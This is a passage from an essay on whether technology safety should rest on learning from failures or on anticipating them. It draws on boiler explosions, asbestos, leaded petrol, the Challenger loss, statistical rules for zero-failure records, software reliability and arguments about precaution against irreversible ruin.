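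Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Inspectors had no criteria to apply and were paid five dollars by the owner of each boat they inspected. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. It also required a safety valve in a locked case, because crews had been tampering with the valves to get more power. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 that Langlois and colleagues project from the earlier trend. Some of that difference may be due to doctor pumps and better water gauges, which spread at about the same time.

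The law of 1852 did not cover factories or locomotives, where people kept making similar errors. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States the previous year, killing 259 people. Users also kept raising the pressure. A typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

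On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people and injuring 117. An inspector had examined the boiler in December and pronounced it perfectly safe. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in The Locomotive, attributes the explosion to the joint where the edges of the steel plates overlapped and were riveted together. A crack could start on the hidden surface between the two plates and spread almost all the way through without leaking. The magazine's owner had insured and inspected the boiler, so it had a motive for calling the crack undetectable. But five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test would find such a crack.

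This time the failure led to a design rule. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, Massachusetts appointed a board that published boiler laws in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915. The code banned overlapping joints along the length of any boiler shell more than 36 inches across (the Brockton boiler was 72). Makers instead had to butt the plates edge to edge and rivet cover strips over the joint. The code grew from 114 small pages in the first edition to more than 16,000 large ones in the 2001 edition. According to ASME, every Canadian province and 49 of the 50 American states have adopted parts of it.

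Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives a total of 127 deaths in North America for the ten years from 1992 to 2001, including those from other pressure vessels. Low water was still the most common cause of boiler accidents.

Wildavsky was right that a rule of trial without error would have stopped the steam engine. Some members of Congress considered outlawing high-pressure boilers in 1824. But learning from failures took about a century and could have been quicker. Leveson notes that Britain enforced strict standards in the later nineteenth century and had only 14 deaths from boiler explosions in 1905. Britain had about half as many people as the United States, which explains very little of the difference in deaths between the two countries. Leveson also thinks Watt's prediction was correct, in which case anticipation would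 have saved lives too. The evidence on Watt's prediction is less clear, since Langlois and colleagues find that in the early years low-pressure boilers injured more steamboat passengers and crew than high-pressure ones did.

### Petroski on failure in design

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote about the history of design, explains in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) why engineers learn more from a collapse than from a structure that stands. He treats each new design as a hypothesis that the structure will carry its loads without failing. A collapse refutes the hypothesis, but a bridge that stands for fifty years doesn't prove it, because the combination of wind and traffic that would bring it down may not have occurred yet. Popper viewed scientific theories in a similar way.

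Petroski adds that success can be dangerous. Engineers copy a design that works, then make it longer, lighter or cheaper, and each success encourages them to go further. Eventually they remove a margin that had been protecting them from something they had not considered. By the 1930s designers were making the decks of suspension bridges very slender. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span 72 times as long as its deck was wide, compared with about 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its designers allowed for the wind pushing the deck sideways, but not for the wind making it heave and twist. In November 1940, four months after it opened, the bridge shook apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges a century earlier, but designers had come to think of those bridges as too primitive to learn from.

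Engineers afterwards tested bridge models in wind tunnels and made the decks stiffer or more streamlined. Petroski's good designer always works this way, imagining each way the structure could fail and calculating how to prevent it. This is anticipation, although most of the failures the designer imagines are drawn from past ones. Petroski's account therefore suits the moderate constructivist better than the strong one. It is also less helpful for a technology with no predecessors, because the designer must then imagine failures without past ones to draw on.

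### The conditions for learning

Steamboats were a fairly good technology to learn from. Explosions were obvious, happened several times in most years, and left wreckage to examine. An explosion killed dozens of people, but it did not stop others from building more boats. The boats also wore out quickly. The average age of the western fleet was only a little over three years, so builders could soon apply a lesson to much of the fleet.

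Wildavsky's argument holds only if people can see the failures, survive them, observe enough of them, trace them to a cause, and correct the cause before the technology is in wide use. Other technologies have met only some of these conditions.

The harm from asbestos appeared too slowly for people to see. In 1930 two British officials, Merewether and Price, reported on the lungs of 363 asbestos workers. None of the 89 with less than five years of exposure had the scarring now called asbestosis, but 17 of the 21 with twenty years or more did. A careful four-year trial would have found nothing wrong. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually takes even longer to appear, often thirty or forty years. Britain recorded 153 deaths from it in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, long after most use of asbestos had stopped.

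A failure can also be visible but hard to trace. Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking. The next year, five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Everyone could see these deaths and their cause, and the manufacturers responded by handling the concentrated additive more carefully. A government committee then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban, although it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure. The manufacturers had corrected a real problem, but a smaller one. The main harm was to children, who breathed and swallowed small amounts of lead from exhaust and lost a few points of intelligence on average. No doctor could tell from one child that petrol was responsible, and there was no unexposed group nearby for comparison because almost everyone lived near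 cars. In the late 1970s, the average American child under six had about 15 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood. By about 1990, after refiners had removed most of the lead from petrol, the figure was under 4.

Rare failures can also be hard to explain. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose designers had replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software. Leveson counts seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Clinics had only eleven of the machines, so none had many cases to compare, and the manufacturer insisted that an overdose was impossible. Then two patients at one clinic in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses three weeks apart. The clinic's physicist and the machine's operator found they could reproduce the fault by correcting a typing mistake very quickly. An earlier model had contained the same kind of error for years, but nobody had noticed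 because its hardware interlocks had prevented any harm.

Whether a failure is survivable depends partly on which people or other living things have to survive it. In the late nineteenth century, nurseries imported Asian chestnut trees carrying a fungus, which killed three or four billion American chestnuts over the next fifty years or so. Congress passed a plant quarantine law in 1912, partly because of the fungus, and the law has probably protected other trees, though it did not help the American chestnut. The main objection to relying on trial and error is that a failure could do irreversible harm to people on that scale.

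Even a lesson that somebody has learned may not reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. This was almost an ideal case for learning, because the cause was known and the reactor, which was running at low power, came to no harm. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island, whose reactor the company had also designed. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse failure, the same kind of valve stuck there and the operators made the same mistake.

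The correction for asbestos came early but was too narrow. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories from 1931, but the rules did little to protect the builders, shipyard workers and electricians who handled the product. American consumption did not peak until 1973. Many buildings still contain asbestos, because replacing the walls of a city's buildings takes longer than replacing a steamboat's boilers.

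### What counts as a failure

Asbestos and leaded petrol both worked. Asbestos resists fire, and lead stops engines knocking. In Karpf's distinction, they belong with the technologies that do harm by working as advertised on a larger scale. An engineer who recorded every fire that got through asbestos insulation and every engine that knocked on leaded petrol could have judged both products excellent.

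Karpf's own example is Apple's AirTag, a small tracker that people attach to their keys. The trackers worked as designed, but stalkers began hiding them in women's bags. Apple later added a warning for people when an unfamiliar AirTag seems to be moving with them. This is trial and error of a sort, but Karpf thinks that someone could have forecast the misuse, and that women would have seen it sooner than the product's designers did.

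Karpf nevertheless thinks that breakdowns get too little attention. In 2023, he was more worried about unreliable AI systems that institutions adopt anyway than about systems that work too well. He points to American state agencies that automated welfare decisions. The data were bad and the inferences drawn from them were worse, but the public could not see either. A list of breakdowns can therefore also be incomplete, if the people who could record them have reasons not to.

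The people who compile a record also have to decide what failed. Investigators attributed 83% of the accidents in the boiler and pressure-vessel figures for 1992 to 2001 to human oversight or lack of knowledge, a category that includes low water. Leveson points out that people in the nineteenth century also blamed operators for most explosions and seldom criticised designers. When a boat's boiler runs low on water at a dock and explodes, investigators can blame the engineer for letting the water run low or the pump for stopping whenever the boat does. If they blame the engineer, the obvious remedy is to train or punish engineers. Blaming the pump leads to a different pump, which still works when the engineer is tired.

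A constructivist can respond by counting every harm as a failure, whether or not anything malfunctioned. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which harms to look for. People find lead in children's blood only by testing for it, and they test only if they already suspect it might be there. A good failure record therefore depends on predicting where failures will occur.

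## How much a record of failures can prove

Suppose an assessor knows which failures to look for, has looked carefully, and has found none. The technology may be very safe, or people may not have used it enough for its faults to appear. Two simple statistical rules help the assessor judge how much this record proves.

### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times without a death. If the true risk of death were 1%, the chance of 100 survivals would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the clean record would be no surprise. If the risk were 3%, the chance would be only about 5%. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesized risk if the observed result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it, so the surgeon can rule out risks above about 3%.

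For n trials without a failure, the limit is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is very close to 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, provided that there were more than 30 patients. The rule gives the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, called the 95% upper bound, and the surgeon's actual risk may be far lower.

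For a single best estimate, people often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives the probability that the next trial will fail, assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The unknown failure rate can be represented by the position of a ball that is equally likely to land anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another ball thrown in the same way, and it counts as a failure if it lands to the left of the first. After n trials without a failure, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1, so the next trial fails only if the new ball lands to the left of them all. Each of the n + 2 balls is equally likely to be leftmost, so the probability of failure is 1/(n + 2).

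| Trials without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 12% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.10% |

Laplace's starting assumption is questionable because it gives an untried technology a 50% chance of failing. After a record with no failures, another common starting assumption gives a chance of failure about half as large as Laplace's. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever the assessor already knows.

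The same article warns that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire. If an older operation has a known risk of 2%, a hospital that assigns the new one its upper bound of 3% will keep the older one, although the new one is probably safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a machine with ten essential parts has run 300 times without failing. The bound for the whole machine is 1%, but an engineer who adds up the 1% bounds for the ten parts will get 10%.

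Both rules assume that every trial involves the same system under the same conditions, that the trials are independent, and that somebody would notice a failure. If all 100 patients were young, the surgeon's record is weak evidence about older ones. If every operation used equipment from one factory batch, the 100 operations amount to a single test of whether batches are reliable.

### The Space Shuttle

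NASA's Space Shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a Shuttle when *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Based on those 24 flights, the 95% upper bound on the risk of losing a Shuttle was about 12% per flight, and Laplace's rule gave an estimate of about 4%. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%.

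In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compares estimates made at NASA of the risk of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman notes that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

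The 24 successful flights could not settle the disagreement. The chance of all 24 succeeding was 79% on the engineers' figure and 99.98% on the managers', so the clean record favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of *Challenger* was much stronger evidence, in the engineers' favour, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on their figure and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'.

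People who wanted a better estimate before the accident had to look beyond the Shuttle. Feynman reports that a range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. The earlier rockets were an imperfect comparison, but they led to estimates much closer to the Shuttle's final record than the managers' figure.

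There had also been warnings on the successful flights. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster rocket, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them, which the designers had not intended. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that it should carry without cracking. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed. Officials nevertheless counted each flight that returned with damaged rings as a success, and took it as a reason to accept damage on the next. An engineer who counted the damage as a failure of the seals would have taken the same flights as a reason not to accept it.

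The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. The discussion centred on the flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather and so showed no clear pattern. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the warmer ones. The air was at 36°F when *Challenger* took off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, so even the bound of 12% did not strictly apply.

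The other loss followed a similar mistake. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had begun to regard it as a maintenance problem.

### Very low failure rates in software

Many technologies need to be far safer than the Shuttle. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not think this unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They ask whether anyone could show that a computer program meets the requirement.

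A version of Laplace's rule applies to programs in continuous use. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running for as long as it already has. An assessor who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to see the program run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

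*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years on average, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

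Testers can try to save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this to a program from an earlier experiment, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs turn up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new bug.

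Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But independence is very hard to check. Butler and Finelli suppose that two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see this happen. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

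These results do not show that the software is dangerous. Some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable, but people learn this from long use of many copies, after they have taken the risk. There is also no single limit for all software, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever having proposed one. Faster computers have made it feasible to run far more simulated tests, but assessors then have to ask whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the testing equipment detects every failure.

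The rule of three also applies to driverless cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of RAND that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate of about one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### Starting from prior evidence

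Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from analysing its design or using similar systems for years. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then revises it as results come in. Few experts can honestly specify a whole prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore requires only one judgement, such as 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Its method then finds the prior that fits this judgement but makes the system look worst. This approach is now called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

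Under the worst prior in this example, there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 1% probability that the system always fails. The chance that the next use fails is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

Even when an assessor can put a limit on how wrong a claimed failure rate could be, a small doubt about the claim still dominates the estimate of risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, with 99% confidence in the claim and a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The assessor can then be sure only that the risk is no more than about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong an official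 safety assessment can occasionally be.

Use without failures gradually reduces the doubt. A long clean record all but rules out a system that fails half the time, because such a system would soon have failed. After n uses, the most important remaining possibility is that the system fails about once in n uses, which is often enough to be dangerous but rare enough that it could easily not have failed yet. If the assessor starts with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, Bishop and colleagues calculate that 1,000 uses without an accident support a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 1,000 for the same record, so the prior evidence lowers the estimate tenfold.

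Cautious assumptions can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider how much testing is needed to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 uses correctly. With Laplace's starting assumption, the program must complete 4,602 uses without failing. If the assessor specifies only part of that assumption and assumes the worst about the rest, the program must complete between about 39,000 and 47,000. With some starting beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

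When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a long run of successes can end up lowering confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, imagine an assessor who thinks there is a small chance, say 5%, that the results tend to repeat each other, perhaps because the tests are all easy in the same way. As successes mount up, the assessor's conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very good program would be expected to pass thousands of tests in a row, but so would a mediocre program that keeps facing the same kind of test. The assessor can't distinguish the two by running more tests of that kind, and so needs different tests.

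A failure record that lacks detail can also lead to wrong conclusions. A driverless car's safety monitor can fail in two ways, by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

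Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much of a safety claim depends on the failure record and how much on what the assessor believed beforehand. A claim of a very low failure rate depends mostly on those prior beliefs, which the assessor has to justify from theory, analysis of the design, or experience with other systems. A constructivist who wants to make such a claim therefore needs some of the evidence that a predictive assessor uses.

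In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose building up a record by starting with limited use and expanding it as safe operation accumulates, which keeps the risk acceptable at each stage. This suits aircraft and cars, but not a technology whose first serious failure could do irreversible harm.

### Changes between trials

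Engineers rarely leave a technology unchanged long enough to collect thousands of identical trials. Each time they change it, they have to decide how much of the old record still counts. If they correct a fault and restart the count from zero, they discard the evidence of the failure. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the correction made no difference. With this approach and Laplace's starting assumption, the program that needed 4,602 uses without a failure needs 9,229 in all if it fails once.

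A system can also stay the same while its surroundings change. The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. A number in the software became too large for the space programmers had allowed, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after lift-off. The fault had been present on every Ariane 4 flight, but none of them could trigger it. Similarly, what works in weaker AI systems may fail in stronger ones.

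### Rare failures that cause most of the harm

The rules so far count failures but ignore how bad each one is. This matters little for surgical deaths, but the harm from some technologies is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and a few events may cause most of the total harm.

Suppose a technology does $1 million of damage in a normal year, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Its expected damage is about $1 billion a year. Even an accurate record covering 50 years has a 95% chance of containing no disaster, and the average damage calculated from it would then be $1 million a year, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

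The error can be large even with thousands of observations. If losses range from $1 to $1 billion, and a loss ten times as large is always ten times as rare, then each of the nine tenfold ranges ($1 to $10, $10 to $100, and so on) contributes equally to the expected total. The largest of 1,000 recorded losses will typically be around $1,000, so the record covers about three of the nine ranges and misses about two thirds of the expected harm.

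In August 1975, a typhoon brought down the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in the Chinese province of Henan. Estimates of the deaths, including those from disease and famine afterwards, range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000, probably more than in all the century's other dam failures combined. An assessor who had calculated the average deaths per dam from the record up to 1974 would have got a figure far too low.

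Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of a huge loss from the pattern of moderately large ones. This works if the same process produces both, as it seems to for earthquakes. It would not have worked for mirror bacteria, because no series of small accidents with ordinary bacteria leads up to an organism that the immune system cannot detect.

### Failures that leave nobody to record them

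No record of failures can include one that killed everyone who could have recorded it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life. Over some period, a huge asteroid hits half of them, and intelligent life survives on only a tenth of those hit. That leaves astronomers on 550 planets, 500 that escaped and 50 that were hit. If they look for a crater from that period, astronomers on only 50 of the 550 planets, or 9%, will find one, although the true risk was 50%. The deadlier the impacts, the fewer astronomers will find a crater.

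In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) denies that estimates from the historical record are biased because only survivors can make them. Suppose the astronomers on one planet find no crater and want to know whether impacts hit half of all planets (the dangerous theory) or never happen (the safe theory). The chance of no impact is 50% on the dangerous theory and 100% on the safe one, so by ordinary reasoning their evidence favours the safe theory by 2 to 1. Someone who believes in the shadow will reply that only survivors can look for craters. On the dangerous theory, 91% of survivors would find none, so the evidence favours the safe theory by only 1.1 to 1.

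But the astronomers can also treat their survival as evidence. If the dangerous theory is true, only 55% of planets would still have astronomers, and 55% of 91% is 50%, which brings the result back to 2 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

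The disagreement therefore depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. One argument against doing so is that a large enough universe would contain astronomers somewhere on either theory, so the existence of some astronomers favors neither. But the astronomers also know, more specifically, that there are still astronomers on their own planet. This seems to me a good reason to side with Thomas, though philosophers disagree about how to reason from such facts. For asteroids, people can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed anyone.

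Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction from natural causes. Because our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, they conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They think survivorship bias is unlikely to change this bound much. But the record covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years, so the rule of three excludes only an annual extinction risk from them above about 4%.

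## The argument for acting on anticipated outcomes

A failure record is a poor guide to any catastrophe that would end the record. People who want assessors to act on anticipated outcomes start from this point and argue roughly as follows:

1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. Once such a harm has happened, it is too late for anyone to use the lesson.
3. So the evidence has to come from theory, meaning what people can work out in advance from things they already understand.
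4. So a credible expectation of irreversible harm can justify restraint before anything has failed.

Critics have objected to every step, and defenders have mostly replied by narrowing the argument.

### Jonas and Bostrom

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) bases his argument on how far the effects of human action now reach. Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time and usually close by. Nobody held a well-meaning person responsible for unintended effects that appeared much later. Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere, and its effects accumulate, so people keep acting in new situations "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". Jonas infers that they have a duty to find out what their technology will do. But he also thinks their ability to predict lags behind their power to act,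 so they must admit how much they don't know.

Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that, because the stakes are so large and the predictions so poor, we should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) quotes a later version of this rule, which is to listen to the forecasts that warn of catastrophe when forecasts conflict.

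The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that Jonas does not prove this axiom at this stage of the argument. Most people would probably accept it for existence. Essence covers much more, because Jonas also worried about biotechnology that might distort human nature, and people disagree about which changes would do that.

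Critics have also called Jonas an eco-authoritarian, because he wondered whether people would limit their consumption without a benign tyranny or a "noble lie". Dinneen replies that these passages are themselves warnings, meant to persuade people to change while they still have a choice.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people manage risk. An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors. With an existential risk, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors". People therefore have to foresee new threats and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them. But Bostrom's list of threats includes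 "something unforeseen", which foresight cannot help prevent.

### Whether the first failure comes too late

One objection to the first step is that almost every serious harm is irreversible in some sense. A death in a road accident is irreversible, and so is the death of a patient waiting for a new drug. If the argument applied to every such harm, it would apply to nearly every decision.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes on probability and risk, and four co-authors deal with this by limiting the argument to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and from which the system cannot recover. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may die, but this doesn't make other pedestrians die, and some of them may become more careful. It therefore matters whether anyone outside the harm is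 left to use the lesson. The chestnut blight was ruin for the American chestnut, but people could still use the lesson to protect other trees.

A critic of the second step can point out that smaller failures often come before disasters. Damaged O-rings preceded the loss of *Challenger*, and a stuck valve at Davis-Besse preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. If people take near misses seriously, they may learn the same lesson without going through a disaster.

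This is a good objection where harm increases gradually, but harm can also come suddenly. *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology by Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, describes *tipping points*, at which a system changes abruptly into a very different state. A shallow lake may stay clear for many years while fertiliser washes into it, and then quickly turn green. Until the lake is close to that point, anyone who weighs the costs and benefits of fertiliser will find little wrong with it. Taleb and his co-authors give the example of the 2008 financial crisis. Economists had called the period since the 1980s "the great moderation" because it was so stable, and people who relied on that record underestimated the danger.

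Mirror bacteria might give no warning either. Somebody has to work out in advance whether a technology will have forerunners, so the second step already depends on theory.

### Whether theory is good enough

The main objection to the third step is that theory is least reliable in the cases where the argument most depends on it. Dupuy and Grinbaum largely agree. They hold that people must try to anticipate nanotechnology's consequences because they could be enormous, but also that its complexity makes anticipating them impossible. These claims conflict, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

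They don't think the precautionary principle resolves this difficulty. A French law of 1995 calls for "proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage, but nobody can say what is proportionate to damage of unknown size. The law also assumes that more research would remove the uncertainty, but research sometimes uncovers unsuspected complications. They also attribute inaction less to uncertainty than to people's inability to believe in a catastrophe even when they know it is coming.

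Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore recommend "ongoing normative assessment", in which people keep revising an image of the future that is "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make them prevent it. Their example is Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that a terrorist attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. Suicide bombers killed 52 people in London the following year.

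This seems a good attitude for someone who already has evidence of a threat, as the police did. It helps less in deciding which threats are real, because an image vivid enough to prompt action can still be false. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves say that the small weight they give the catastrophe is not an estimate of its probability.

Taleb and his co-authors have a more useful reply. Scientists can often tell whether a technology's harm would stay local or spread, even when they can't predict what the harm will be. Taleb and his co-authors therefore treat nuclear power more leniently than genetically modified crops. A reactor accident does most of its damage in one region, and scientists have studied the risks closely, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power as long as they use it in small quantities. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and are in a great deal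 of processed food, so the paper argues for severe limits on them. Failure history would suggest the opposite, since several reactors had melted down by the time the paper was written and modified crops had caused no comparable disaster.

But an organism that can spread isn't necessarily harmful. Adamala and colleagues explain both why mirror bacteria might spread and why they might kill. The case against genetically modified crops is much vaguer about what would cause the damage. The risk of spreading also varies by crop. Maize, for example, cannot scatter its own seed and hardly survives without farmers, although its pollen can reach other maize.

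A numerical example illustrates the paper's claim that distrust of theory makes ruin more likely. Suppose a climate model predicts 3°C of warming, disaster begins at 5°C, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. Disaster is then four standard deviations above the prediction, and its probability is about 1 in 30,000. A sceptic who trusts the model less and doubles the standard deviation to one degree should put the probability at about 1 in 44. The argument holds only if the sceptic thinks the model might be wrong in either direction. A sceptic who has reason to think the model overestimates warming can be less worried.

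### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb and his co-authors also argue that small risks of ruin add up. A gambler who keeps making bets that could take everything will eventually lose everything and be unable to keep playing, even if each bet is very safe. If a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
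|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 90% | 82% | 82% |

Making a constant risk ten times smaller only makes the same decline in the chance of survival take ten times as long. If the risk instead halves every century, the yearly chances of ruin add up to 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second, 0.025 in the third and so on, never totalling more than 0.2. When the yearly chances are small, the chance of survival is about e⁻ˢ, where S is their sum, so here it levels off at about e⁻⁰·², or 82%. Ruin is certain in the long run only if the sum grows without limit.

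Even then, ruin may be very far off. Suppose the chance is 0.1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of ruin in the first million years is only about 1.4%.

Much therefore depends on whether the yearly risk is falling. A constructivist can say that such risks usually fall, as they did with steamboat boilers. But boatbuilders learned from explosions that left other boats afloat, and people cannot learn this way from a technology whose only serious failure is ruin. The risk can also rise, for example if the technology gets cheaper and more people can use it carelessly.

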